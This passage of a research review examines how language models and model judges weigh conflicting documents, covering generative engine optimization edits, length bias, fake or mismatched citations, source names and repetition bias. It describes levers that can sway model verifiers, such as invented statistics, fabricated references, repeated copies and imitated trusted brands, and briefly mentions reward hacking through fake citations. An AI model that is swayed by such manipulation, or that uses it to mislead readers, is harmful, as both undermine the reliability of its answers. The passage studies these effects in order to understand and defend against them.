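The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is a relative gain of 41% and is the main basis for the often-repeated claim that these edits raise visibility by up to 40%. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, warns against overinterpreting that figure. The edited page was already in the prompt, so the experiment does not show that a search engine would find it more often or that more people would visit it. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested the edits on Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, but again supplied the pages directly, this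 time as uploaded files. In that test, quotations raised visibility from 24.1% to 29.1%.

A page can also be visible in an answer without the model accepting its claim. If a chatbot writes that a hotel blog gives 50 days but field studies found about 30, the blog appears in the answer even though the chatbot favors the field studies. Quotations and statistics are easy to copy into an answer, so they could raise a page's share of the text without making the model more likely to accept the page's conclusion.

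Because the shares add up to 100%, a page can gain only if another loses. When Aggarwal and colleagues edited all five pages at once, adding quotations doubled the visibility of the page Google ranked fifth and cut the top-ranked page's visibility by 23%.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested most of the same edits, plus two of their own, on about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. Three of their six subject areas involved recommending products, and the other three involved answering questions. They measured how many places earlier the answer cited a document after the edit. With GPT-4o mini, only three of the 54 combinations of edit and subject area showed a statistically significant gain, all in product recommendation. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did. Moving an unedited document to the top of the prompt worked far better. In question answering, GPT-4o mini then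 cited it between 0.70 and 1.54 places earlier.

Adding statistics to a document lowered its rank on some types of question. With GPT-4o mini, the average drop was 0.53 places on general web questions and 0.80 on debate questions, and the drops with Haiku were nearly the same. These losses are probably reliable, although the paper tested only for significant gains. The 0.80 drop comes from 142 questions with a standard deviation of 1.70, so it is more than five standard errors below zero.

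So the same kind of edit raised a page's share of the answer in one study and delayed its first citation in another. Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the measures, since a model can write a lot about a document that it cites late. In the GEO study, position-adjusted scores are slightly lower than plain word counts, but eight of the nine edits still beat the unedited page, so Puerto and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that these scores generally fall. The two studies also used different models and documents, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

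An edit can also make a page less likely to be retrieved for the model to read. Martinez describes a 2026 test called SAGEO Arena, in which pages first had to be retrieved from a collection of about 171,000 documents. Optimizing the body text lowered a page's presence in the top 20 results by about 9% and its final citations by 6%.

### Grading two answers

Developers often compare chatbots by asking another language model which of two answers to a question is better. These model judges have a reputation for preferring the longer answer. To correct for this bias, Dubois and colleagues proposed length-controlled scoring in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots this way. The method estimates which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long.

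*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that also take images, uses a simpler measure of the bias itself:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter.

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 85% of the pairs in which they preferred the longer answer and 65% of the pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. The 20-point difference is its length bias. This measure can mislead because the second group of pairs may be harder to judge. If a short answer wins only because the long one contains a subtle error, a judge that misses the error will appear biased toward longer answers.

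Padding an answer without improving it tests the effect of length more directly. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with five judges. Three preferred the padded answers, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12) and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, all five judges correctly chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A judge that ignored length would also do this, because the truncated answer is missing content that matters.

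Newer results are mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured 21 judges, including GPT-4o, on a set of conversational questions called MT-Bench and found a length bias below 0.011 in every one. The paper cautions that it used only one set of grading instructions and one definition of the bias. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which compares model judgments with human ones on questions that need long answers, suggests that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 may still favor longer answers. Anyone who relies on a judge would therefore have to test it on their own task. Results for judges are also a poor guide to how a verifier treats long documents.

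### Does a longer document win when documents disagree?

There is very little evidence that length alone makes a document more convincing to a verifier. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) report a fairly direct test in an appendix to *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They gave GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B a question with two passages, one of ordinary length and one of more than 300 words, and asked which passage the model had used. The ordinary passages averaged about 100 words in one dataset and 70 in the other.

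| Source of the questions | GPT-3.5 chose the long passage | LLaMA-2 chose the long passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52% | 43.5% |
| MS MARCO | 40% | 55.5% |

The figures fall on both sides of 50%. They come from only 100 passages, so anything from about 40% to 60% is compatible with no preference, and the test could have missed a moderate preference in either direction. Both passages contained the same correct answer, so the models never had to choose between conflicting answers. A model's report of which passage it used may also be inaccurate.

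Chen and colleagues suggest that length made little difference because the useful information took up a small part of the passage, whether the passage was long or short. That would also explain why length might affect graders and verifiers differently, since an essay grader has reason to reward extra detail while a verifier checking an incubation period needs only one number.

The ConflictingQA results also suggest, though less directly, that length does not help a passage win. Longer passages tend to have a larger vocabulary and more background, and neither of these helped.

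Long documents often contain more of what a reader needs, and models respond to that. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) ran 252,000 trials in which six models answered a shopping question from two versions of a product review. The versions differed in only one respect, and their lengths were within 5% of each other. When they differed in depth of coverage, most of the models were much more likely to cite the deeper version first. If the deeper version had also been longer, as it usually would be on the web, the result could easily have been mistaken for a preference for length.

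Length could still matter during retrieval. Usmanova and colleagues found that retrievers sometimes favor long documents regardless of relevance. Length may also make an answer harder to find. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) found that Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, answered 73.9% of questions correctly from full Wikipedia pages and 77.9% from summaries less than half as long. The same summaries slightly lowered accuracy for the other three models they tested.

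### Do models prefer text written by models?

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* tested several possible reasons why language models preferred model-written passages to Wikipedia ones. It ruled out length by keeping the average lengths of the two within 3% of each other.

A model might also prefer a generated passage because it matches the answer the model would give from memory. To test this, the researchers kept only the questions on which the model's answer from memory differed from the answers in both passages. GPT-3.5 still gave the generated passage's answer 68% of the time and the Wikipedia passage's answer 13% of the time, even though only the Wikipedia passage had the correct answer. It gave its answer from memory less than 1% of the time. A weak retriever did not explain the preference either. For LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest model, the preference score was about 0.50 with passages from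 two different retrievers and 0.47 with passages chosen by human annotators.

That leaves the two explanations described earlier, closeness to the question and completeness. Chen and colleagues' results help test both because they produced their passages differently. They had GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 rewrite human-written passages, then replaced the correct answer with a false one in some copies. Each model then chose between a true human passage and its own false rewrite. GPT-3.5 followed the true passage about 70% of the time, and LLaMA-2 did so between 67% and 81% of the time, depending on the dataset.

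Memory explains only some of this success. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 favored true passages over false ones 59% of the time even when it had failed to answer the question correctly in five attempts without a passage. A false answer inserted into a finished text may clash with the sentences around it, which would help the model identify the false passage.

When Chen and colleagues instead had the models write new passages directly from a question and its answer, GPT-3.5 preferred these to the human-written ones 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. For GPT-3.5, then, whether a passage was written to answer the question mattered more than who wrote it. LLaMA-2 fits this explanation less well, since it chose the new passages only 38% and 57% of the time.

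The same two models did favor their own writing when grading passages. On a quality scale from 1 to 5, GPT-3.5 gave the human passages from Natural Questions an average of 4.00 and its own rewrites 4.13. When the instructions instead stressed a passage's suitability for answering the question, GPT-3.5 no longer showed a significant preference, though LLaMA-2 still did.

Model-written pages may have an advantage at retrieval, before a model weighs the evidence. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that such text tends to be more predictable (lower in perplexity) than human text. Across about 57.6 million question-document pairs, retrievers tended to give more predictable documents higher scores. A verifier with no preference for model-written text could therefore still receive a lot of it.

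### Lists, prose and broken sentences

Ross and colleagues also tested whether the way a document presents its information affects models' accuracy. They took 2,391 questions, retrieved five Wikipedia pages for each, and made sure at least one page contained the answer. They then converted all five pages into another form and measured the accuracy of four models. For each form, they also recorded answer retention, the share of pages containing the correct answer that still supported it after conversion. The table shows the results for Qwen 3.5 9B.

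| Form of the pages | Length (% of original) | Answer retention (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prose | 100 | 98.6 | 81.3 |
| Paraphrase by Llama | 105 | 99.2 | 81.2 |
| Bulleted facts by Gemma | 119 | 98.8 | 81.1 |
| Half the words deleted, leaving broken sentences | 47 | 98.5 | 79.0 |
| Short summary by Llama, written for the question | 1.7 | 95.2 | 80.8 |
| Snippet picked by word matching | 3.6 | 52.8 | 60.7 |

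Bulleted lists did about as well as prose, and even broken sentences did only two points worse. The two shortest forms differ by 20 points because one usually kept the answer, while the other left it out nearly half the time. Gemma and Llama models gave similar results, but Mistral Nemo often did better with shorter text.

Every page in a prompt had the same format, so these results show that models can read lists as well as prose, but not which they would believe if the two disagreed. Vishwakarma and colleagues compared formats directly by pairing a review in organized sections with the same review in dense paragraphs, and found no consistent preference. Across the six models, the odds of citing the organized version first ranged from 0.78 to 1.68 times the odds of citing the dense one first. Neither experiment paired a table with a paragraph that gave a different answer. A table of incubation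 periods might look authoritative to a model, or it might just make the number easier to find.

### Why the same edit can look useless or powerful

Confident tone is a good example because four of the studies tested it, with very different results.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Web passage and a more confident rewrite | Which side the answer takes | No gain over the control |
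| Aggarwal and colleagues | Web page and a more authoritative rewrite | Share of the answer | Rise from 19.3% to 21.3% |
| Puerto and colleagues (GPT-4o mini) | Document and a more authoritative rewrite | Order of citation | Change of −0.04 to +0.11 places |
| Vishwakarma and colleagues | Confident review and a heavily hedged one | Which version the answer cites first | Odds 2.7 to 754 times higher for the confident one |

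Much of the difference probably arises because most web pages already state their claims fairly firmly, so a rewrite can't make them much firmer. Vishwakarma and colleagues instead compared a firm review with one hedged throughout, in which a vacuum cleaner "might possibly deliver cleaning with what could be around 30,000 Pa". That wording would put off a human shopper too. It also makes a weaker claim, so the comparison varies the content as well as the tone.

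Experiments that compare nearly identical documents make small preferences look large. If two reviews differ only in how confident they sound, even a slight preference for confidence can decide almost every trial. Real pages also differ in relevance, detail and age, any of which can outweigh tone. The odds ratio is a reasonable measure of whether a cue affects a model's choice, but it greatly overstates what a website owner would gain by changing that cue.

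Edits described as stylistic often change the content too. Adding a statistic, unlike adding a heading, gives the model new information to report. One GEO edit inserted a "staggering 70%" rise in the use of robots into a page that had no such figure. A gain from that edit is little evidence of the effect of numerical style, and an invented figure could produce the same gain as a true one.

The test by Wan and colleagues is the most relevant of the four for a verifier, because only it made the model choose between opposing answers. It found no benefit from sounding confident, but its models date from 2023. The newer experiments measured what models quote, and a model may well quote the hotel's confident sentence about 50 days and still answer 30.

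## Do citations make a model believe a claim?

The hotel's blog ended with a footnote number that led nowhere. Adding references to a passage did little or nothing to raise its win-rate in ConflictingQA, though it raised a page's share of the answer in the GEO experiments. Neither test separated true claims from false ones, or real references from invented ones. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, made both distinctions with AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts. They conclude that both real and invented citations make models less accurate, because models defer to authority. But in their results, several of the models seem less likely to accept a claim when it has a citation.

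Another benchmark with the same name, *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026), tested whether models can rank websites and well-known names by their standing, rather than whether citations make models believe a claim.

### Crossing true claims with real citations

Khurana and colleagues took 110,282 claims from four existing datasets, which cover general knowledge (FEVER), science exam questions, medical exam questions and court rulings. They turned exam questions into claims by writing "The answer to [question] is [answer]", using the right answer for a true claim and a wrong one for a false claim.

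They then added citations, with two cited prompts for every claim. This produced four conditions of about 55,000 prompts each, pairing true or false claims with real or fabricated citations. Each claim also appeared without a citation as a baseline. Each citation had an author, a venue and a year. To fabricate a citation, they combined a surname from a list sorted by country with one of 480 venues, which they had divided into four tiers of prestige. They used forty templates to vary the wording, from "According to [source]" at the start of the sentence to a footnote at the end.

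"Real" means only that the publication exists. The science claims came from exam questions and the science citations from a separate collection of research papers, so a real paper might have nothing to do with the claim it was attached to. Half of the citations also came from a different field than the claim. General knowledge had no scholarly citations of its own, so its "real" citations came from science, medicine and law. A claim could then look like this invented example: "According to a 2011 article in a journal of liver disease, the Backstreet Boys formed in 1993." The date is right, but a careful reader would question why a liver journal was cited for it.

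### How the group scored the answers

Three small open models answered the full set of prompts, and four others answered a balanced sample of 15,000. Another small model, Qwen3-8B, used the correct label and the details of the citation to judge whether each response was hallucinated. Two researchers also labeled 1,500 of the responses and agreed with each other on 90.7% of them. This shows that people can apply the hallucination label consistently, but it does not measure how often the judge was right.

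The main measure is lift, in percentage points:

lift = hallucination rate with the citation − hallucination rate without it.

The group subtracted the rate for all uncited claims in some comparisons and the rate for uncited claims of the same kind in others. The lifts in this table use only true claims.

| Model | True claim, no citation (%) | True claim, fabricated citation (%) | Reported lift (points) | False claim, no citation (%) |
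|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 43.8 | 22.3 | 39.9 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6 | 37.3 | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1 | 47.1 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5 | 22.7 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9 | 40.6 | 3.8 | 21.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0 | 24.1 | 3.7 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0 | 16.3 | 3.2 | 19.4 |

For the three models run on the full set, the lift differs from the gap between the columns by up to a point, probably because their baselines came from the full set rather than the sample.

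Fabricated citations made all seven models worse on true claims, by 3 to 22 points. Real citations made six of them worse, by up to 15.6 points for GPT 5.4 mini. Larger models were no less affected than smaller ones.

Khurana and colleagues also state that every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations, but their baselines contradict this for two of the seven models. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24.1% of true claims with fabricated citations and 42.2% of false claims with no citation. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 16.3% and 19.4%. The statement is also wrong for these two models if it covers only prompts with citations, because fabricated citations made Gemma 3 even less accurate on false claims and left DeepSeek's accuracy on them about the same.

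### Deference or suspicion?

If citations make a model more likely to accept a claim, it should make fewer errors on true claims that carry them and more on false ones. The opposite should happen if citations make it less likely to accept a claim.

None of the seven models showed the pattern that deference predicts, which is fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku did the reverse. Fabricated citations raised their error rates on true claims by 15 to 22 points and lowered them on false claims, by 6.5 points for Claude and 13.9 for Llama. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, by up to 4.6 points on the false ones. DeepSeek's error rate on false claims hardly changed.

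Khurana and colleagues recognize the split, and suggest that a citation prompts some model families to check a claim and others to endorse it. But they still describe the errors on true claims as a failure of reasoning "under authority pressure". Doubting the true claim that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1993 because the cited source is a liver journal is a mistake, but it isn't caused by trusting the journal too much.

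It is harder to explain why some models got worse on both kinds of claim. They may have accepted the citation and invented details about a study that doesn't exist, or the extra text alone may have caused the errors. A single label for hallucination doesn't separate these errors from a flat denial of the fact. Khurana and colleagues also don't report how the judge marked responses that accepted the fact but questioned the study, which would be the best response to a fabricated citation.

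The headline finding that any citation increases hallucination is an average over equal numbers of true and false claims. Fabricated citations raised Claude's error rate by 15.0 points on true claims and lowered it by 6.5 points on false ones, an average rise of about 4 points. If fewer than roughly 30% of the claims had been true, the same citations would have lowered its overall error rate. Fact-checkers mostly look at claims that somebody already doubts, so results from a balanced set may be a poor guide to what citations would do in their work.

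The results by subject give some support to the idea that mismatched citations make models doubt a claim. Error rates on true claims with fabricated citations were highest in general knowledge (77.9% for Llama and 77.4% for Claude), where an academic citation usually looks out of place. Legal claims were the least affected, especially when the citation was also legal. DeepSeek made errors on 7.0% of legal claims with a legal citation and 35.7% of those with a citation from another field. But Claude's accuracy differed by no more than about half a point between matched and mismatched citations, so mismatch can't explain its large lift. Claude may have rejected the claims for some other reason, such as not recognizing the citations.

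The citation's wording also made a difference of 4 to 17 points, depending on the model. Opening with "According to [source]" was the riskiest or second-riskiest format in five models, while giving only a surname and year was the safest in six.

### Does the name of the journal matter?

The prestige of the venue appeared to make no difference. Error rates varied by 0.5 to 3.7 points across the four tiers, and they did not rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model. The region associated with the author's surname also had little effect. Error rates varied by 0.7 to 1.9 points across regions in the three models that ran on the full set. Older citations produced error rates at most 2 points higher than recent ones.

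The results for surnames and venues are reassuring about one kind of unfairness, but they are weak evidence that models ignore prestige, because Khurana and colleagues report the rates for each tier without separating true claims from false ones. If citing a famous journal made a model more willing to accept any claim, the model would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. These changes would largely cancel out in a set with equal numbers of true and false claims.

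*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) added a line to medical exam questions in which a person of stated rank endorsed one of the answers. When a board-certified physician endorsed the right answer, the accuracy of a small DeepSeek-R1 model rose by 38 points, and when the physician endorsed a wrong one, it fell by 36. Averaging the two gives a change of about one point, which could hide both effects.

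### False claims only

Earlier evidence that models defer to citations comes from FalseCite, a dataset of about 82,000 false claims from FEVER and the same science exam collection. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) gave three older models each claim in three versions: alone, with a random invented citation, and with an invented citation on the same topic. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4.1, used as a judge, marked as hallucinated.

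| Citation | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 34.6% | 24.0% |
| Random | 77.9% | 53.3% | 63.6% |
| Fitted to the topic | 70.8% | 45.8% | 61.0% |

GPT-4o mini's rate more than doubled, while its successor, GPT 5.4 mini, became more accurate on false claims when Khurana's group added fabricated citations. OpenAI's training may have changed the model's behavior between the two versions, but the comparison can't establish this because the tests also used different prompts and judges.

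The judge in FalseCite was right only 75.2% of the time on HaluEval, a separate test of spotting hallucinations, and could not look up sources. Errors at a constant rate could not have produced a jump of nearly 40 points, but the citations seem to have affected the judge too. In one example, it accepted the statement that the Golden State Warriors play only in California, supposedly from The Wall Street Journal, on the grounds that the team's home games are there. In another, it marked a response as hallucinated when the source was implausible. If it often marked responses down for implausible sources, some of the extra hallucinations with random citations came from the judge rather than the models.

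FalseCite also contains only false claims, so a rise in errors could mean that the models had become more likely to accept claims in general or just less accurate.

### Fake references in front of model judges

Citations may work differently when a model compares two answers. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Hardy Chen and others found that fake references swayed both human and model judges. Ye, Wang and colleagues built on that work in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) with CALM, a collection of bias tests. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a fake book reference, web address or quotation for the worse answer in each of 150 pairs where one answer was known to be better. Then they counted how often a judge's verdict stayed the same after the references were added.

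Judges sometimes give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so some verdicts may have changed even without a fake reference. The last column shows how many more verdicts changed with a fake reference than when the prompt was simply repeated. This difference is approximate because Ye and colleagues measured the repeats on a larger set of pairs.

| Judge | Same verdict on a repeat (%) | Same verdict with a fake reference (%) | Difference (points) |
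|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 90.6 | 66.2 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 78.7 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4 | 77.9 | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4 | 79.6 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5 | 86.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6 | 84.6 | 1.0 |

Web addresses had the least effect. These figures don't show the direction of the changes, though Ye and colleagues describe a case in which a judge openly favored an answer because of its citations.

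Citing an authority doesn't always make a model more likely to believe a claim. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) attached statements of authority to wrong answers and measured models' accuracy. On exam questions in four subjects, the average for five models fell by 11 to 17 points. On pairs of answers ranked by human preference, it barely fell, and on one of those datasets it rose by 8 points. GPT-4o fell from 53% to 38% in chemistry but rose from 66% to 80% on that preference dataset, so the statements seem to have made wrong answers more convincing to the same model in one setting and less convincing in the other. Extended reasoning sometimes helped a great deal. In mathematics, accuracy fell only from 94% to 91% for DeepSeek-R1, but from 60% to 33% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without extended reasoning.

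In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated CALM's tests on newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and tried the reference on both the better and the worse answer. They did this because a judge that rewards references goes wrong only when the worse answer has one, while a judge that distrusts references goes wrong only when the better answer has one.

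Some changed verdicts arguably should not count as bias. An invented reference is a defect in an answer, so a judge that detects one can reasonably mark the answer down.

It is doubtful that model judges notice when an answer's citations don't match its reference list. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences of researchers and four open models on cited answers to scientific questions. In one dataset of 169 comparisons, some answers had a citation number with no matching entry in the reference list, or an entry that was never cited. Researchers clearly marked these answers down, but the models did not do so to a comparable degree.

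Hou and colleagues then corrupted the reference lists. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the years made all four models 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer the answer. Wrong past years reduced the preference more than future years did, even though a paper can't have been published in the future. Swapping the web addresses between references, which sends a reader to the wrong papers, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points. The references evidently affected the models' preferences, but the size of the effect poorly matched how wrong the references were.

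In a larger dataset of 12,249 comparisons, all four models favored answers that spread their citations over more sources, but none significantly favored answers with more citations. One model, trained specifically as a judge, strongly preferred fewer. This qualifies a result in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), where a simple scoring model that saw only surface features of citations learned to reward quantity. The paper also found that asking chat-trained models for citations sharply increases how often they invent them, so a verifier may encounter many fake references that nobody planted to deceive it.

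### Why references did not help documents win

These results are compatible with the failure of added references in ConflictingQA. Each passage in ConflictingQA was several hundred words long and already argued for an answer, so a few references changed little of what the model read. In AuthorityBench and FalseCite, the model read a single sentence with no evidence, so it could judge the claim only by the citation and what it had learned in training. It is not surprising that the citation had more influence there.

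References may also have made some of Wan and colleagues' passages more credible and others less so, which would leave the overall win rate almost unchanged. The gains reported in GEO were in visibility rather than belief, so neither explanation is needed for them.

None of these experiments tested citations to real studies that support the claim, which are the kind that ought to persuade a model. Most of the models could not open the sources anyway. In the ornithologists' passage, a reference to their nest records would be a good reason to prefer 30 days, but only for a verifier that could look up the records.

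## Does it matter who is said to have made the claim, or how often it is repeated?

Apart from any citations in its text, a document may carry the name or web address of its own publisher. If the 30-day figure for plover eggs appeared under the name of a wildlife agency and the 50-day figure under a stranger's username, most people would lean towards the agency. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether language models do the same, and whether stating something twice can outweigh the name attached to it. (This is Jakob Schuster, not the Tal Schuster who studied FEVER.)

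### A test with invented facts and invented sources

The group used fictional facts and newspapers because a model might answer questions about real facts from memory, and what it had learned about a particular real newspaper might affect its answer. They started from 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities in an existing dataset called NeoQA, and changed one detail at a time to an equally plausible value, for example by moving a date of birth by up to a year. This gave them 7,440 conflict pairs, each made up of two tables that differ in only one value. When the tables had no sources attached, the models chose the altered value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, so neither version had much of an advantage.

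The sources were of four types:

- government agencies, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights
- newspapers, such as the Arvenholm Examiner
- people with common American names, such as Natalie Kennedy
- social media users, such as @GrantedMortal7505.

None of the named sources exists, but the 13 models sorted such names into the right types at least 98% of the time. The models were all open-weight, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each read two conflicting tables and had to answer a question about the disputed value with "A" or "B".

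The group measured source preference, which is the change in a model's answer probability when sources are attached to otherwise unchanged conflicting information. For a conflict between tables A and B,

SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources).

The group scaled the probabilities of A and B to add up to 1. A positive score means that A's source helped A more than B's source helped B. The group presented every pair in both orders and averaged the scores.

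Suppose a table from the civil registry gives a woman's year of birth as 1986, and a table from a social media user gives it as 1987. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Order | P(1986) without sources | P(1986) with sources | SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry's table first | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| Registry's table second | 0.36 | 0.61 | +0.25 |

The average is 0.20, or 20 percentage points in favor of the registry. This model also favors whichever table comes first, but it does so with and without the sources, so the subtraction largely removes that effect. The score measures a shift in probability, which doesn't always change the answer. The registry's name changes the answer only in the second row, since in the first the model would have answered 1986 anyway.

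### Agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals

All 13 models favored a table with any of the four types of source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the overall order was government, then newspapers, then people and social media users, with the last two nearly tied. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Agreement between the models' rankings was 0.74 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Jakob Schuster and colleagues also found that models with a strong position bias tended to have weaker source preferences, so the preferences might look larger if the order of the tables mattered less.

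The ranking held with new answer labels, a reworded instruction and a prompt that drew less attention to sources. In that last prompt, a table without a source had no source line instead of the words "No source available". Almost all the models still favored institutions over the table without a source, though less strongly, and an individual's name no longer helped consistently. Some of the apparent benefit of having a source therefore came from the words "No source available" on the other table.

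Every model also preferred newspapers with a high stated circulation (25,000 to 600,000 rather than 100 to 5,000) and social media users with more followers. To check that the models weren't simply responding to large numbers, the researchers relabeled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared.

Personal traits had only weak effects. Most models slightly favored older people, women, people with academic titles and newspapers from the same region as the subject. Mammen and colleagues, by contrast, found that a physician's endorsement had a large effect on medical exam questions. A physician has relevant expertise on those questions, whereas a doctorate is little evidence that somebody knows the capacity of a concert hall.

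The models couldn't find out which table was right, so declining to answer was arguably best. When given the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom used it. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest average probability without sources, 59.4%, while eight models gave it less than 10%. With the option added, the ranking of sources stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models.

The group also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without any tables. The models usually showed a stronger preference in the same direction, but in 38 of 195 combinations of model and comparison they showed a significant preference in the opposite direction. A model's stated opinion of two sources therefore doesn't always predict which one it will follow.

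### Saying it twice

The next experiment set a government agency, the source type models followed most, against social media users, and gave the users' side one of three advantages. The last column of the table shows how far each advantage moved the source preference on average, compared with when each side had one table.

| Advantage for the users' side | Copies of the users' table | Users named | Shift (points) |
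|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| Two users named on one table | 1 | 2 | 6.17 |
| One user, with the same table twice | 2 | 1 | 30.04 |

All 13 models switched to the users' side when the prompt contained two copies of the claim, even if both came from the same user. But they stayed with the agency when a single copy was attributed to two users. This is repetition bias, the extra weight a model gives to information because it appears more than once, even from the same source. Attributing the second copy to a different person added only about four points.

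A simple calculation shows how far this is from sensible practice. Suppose that a user is right 70% of the time and the agency 80%, that their errors are independent, and that the two answers are equally likely at the outset. The odds in favor of a single user's answer are

(0.7 / 0.3) ÷ (0.8 / 0.2) = 0.58,

so the agency's answer is the better bet. A second independent user multiplies these odds by 0.7 / 0.3, which raises them to 1.36 and makes the users' answer the better bet. Against an agency that is right 90% of the time, two users would still fall short, at 0.60. A second copy from the same user should leave the odds where they were, because it was certain to agree with the first. So a second person can be a good reason to change sides and a second copy never is, yet the models responded strongly to the copy and weakly to the person.

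The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the second user in the single-table version is just one more name in a header, easy to overlook, whereas a second table takes up many lines. The repeated tables were also identical, while websites that spread a claim often reword it, so the experiment doesn't show whether three paraphrases would sway the models as much as three copies.

Repetition also swayed models when no source was given. They mostly favored two copies of a table marked "No source available" over a single table with a named source. The bias was strongest when neither side had a source, so names still had some effect. People show a similar bias, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, in which statements seem truer the second time they encounter them. Jakob Schuster and colleagues later trained a small model to resist repetition, with considerable success.

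### Real newspapers, journals and shops

Names that appear in a model's training data could influence it more than invented ones, or at least differently. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with the names of real news outlets, academic publications and online shops. They gave a model two items with the same meaning, such as two versions of a news story, under different names and asked it to choose the better one. They repeated this for every pair of names and calculated how often the model chose the item under each name.

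The preferences depended on the subject. The New England Journal of Medicine won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and medicine, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. The electronics chain Best Buy won 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. This is much closer than a fixed ranking to how reputation ought to work. There were exceptions, such as *Symmetry*, a mathematics and physics journal that ranked above some specialist conferences for papers on computational linguistics.

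Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed with each other. Khan's group searched ten large collections of training text to test whether some outlets ranked high because their names often appear near the phrase "journalistic standards". This did not explain the rankings. CNN and the BBC ranked high even though they appeared near the phrase less often than Fox News, which ranked low.

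How a source's name was written could matter as much as which organization it referred to. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Many models also treated "K years old" and "established in year Y" differently, although both give the same information about an outlet's age. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit these differences by imitating a trusted brand.

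In a more realistic test, the models chose among three articles about the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The 3,855 events came from AllSides, a site that collects such coverage. Many of the larger models favored the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the group swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the choices shifted noticeably with the names. Telling the models not to favor any source did little, and sometimes increased the imbalance.

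Relying on the outlet's name is easier to defend when two stories say the same thing and the model is asked which has higher journalistic standards, because the outlet's reputation is almost the only thing left to judge by. Choosing a different article because the labels were switched is harder to defend. Neither test asked a model to decide which of two conflicting claims was true.

### Can a preferred source beat better content?

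In *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026), Song, Park and colleagues followed up both studies with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They tested 12 models as search agents, which write their own queries and choose from the results. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. A separate model, which couldn't see the source, judged which of the request's requirements each result met. The group then compared results from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated the list so that each result appeared in every position.

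Every model favored some sites and avoided others. Ten of the 12 favored Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. The group then looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of them. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agents chose the worse result a median of 68% of the time. They chose it 2% of the time when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

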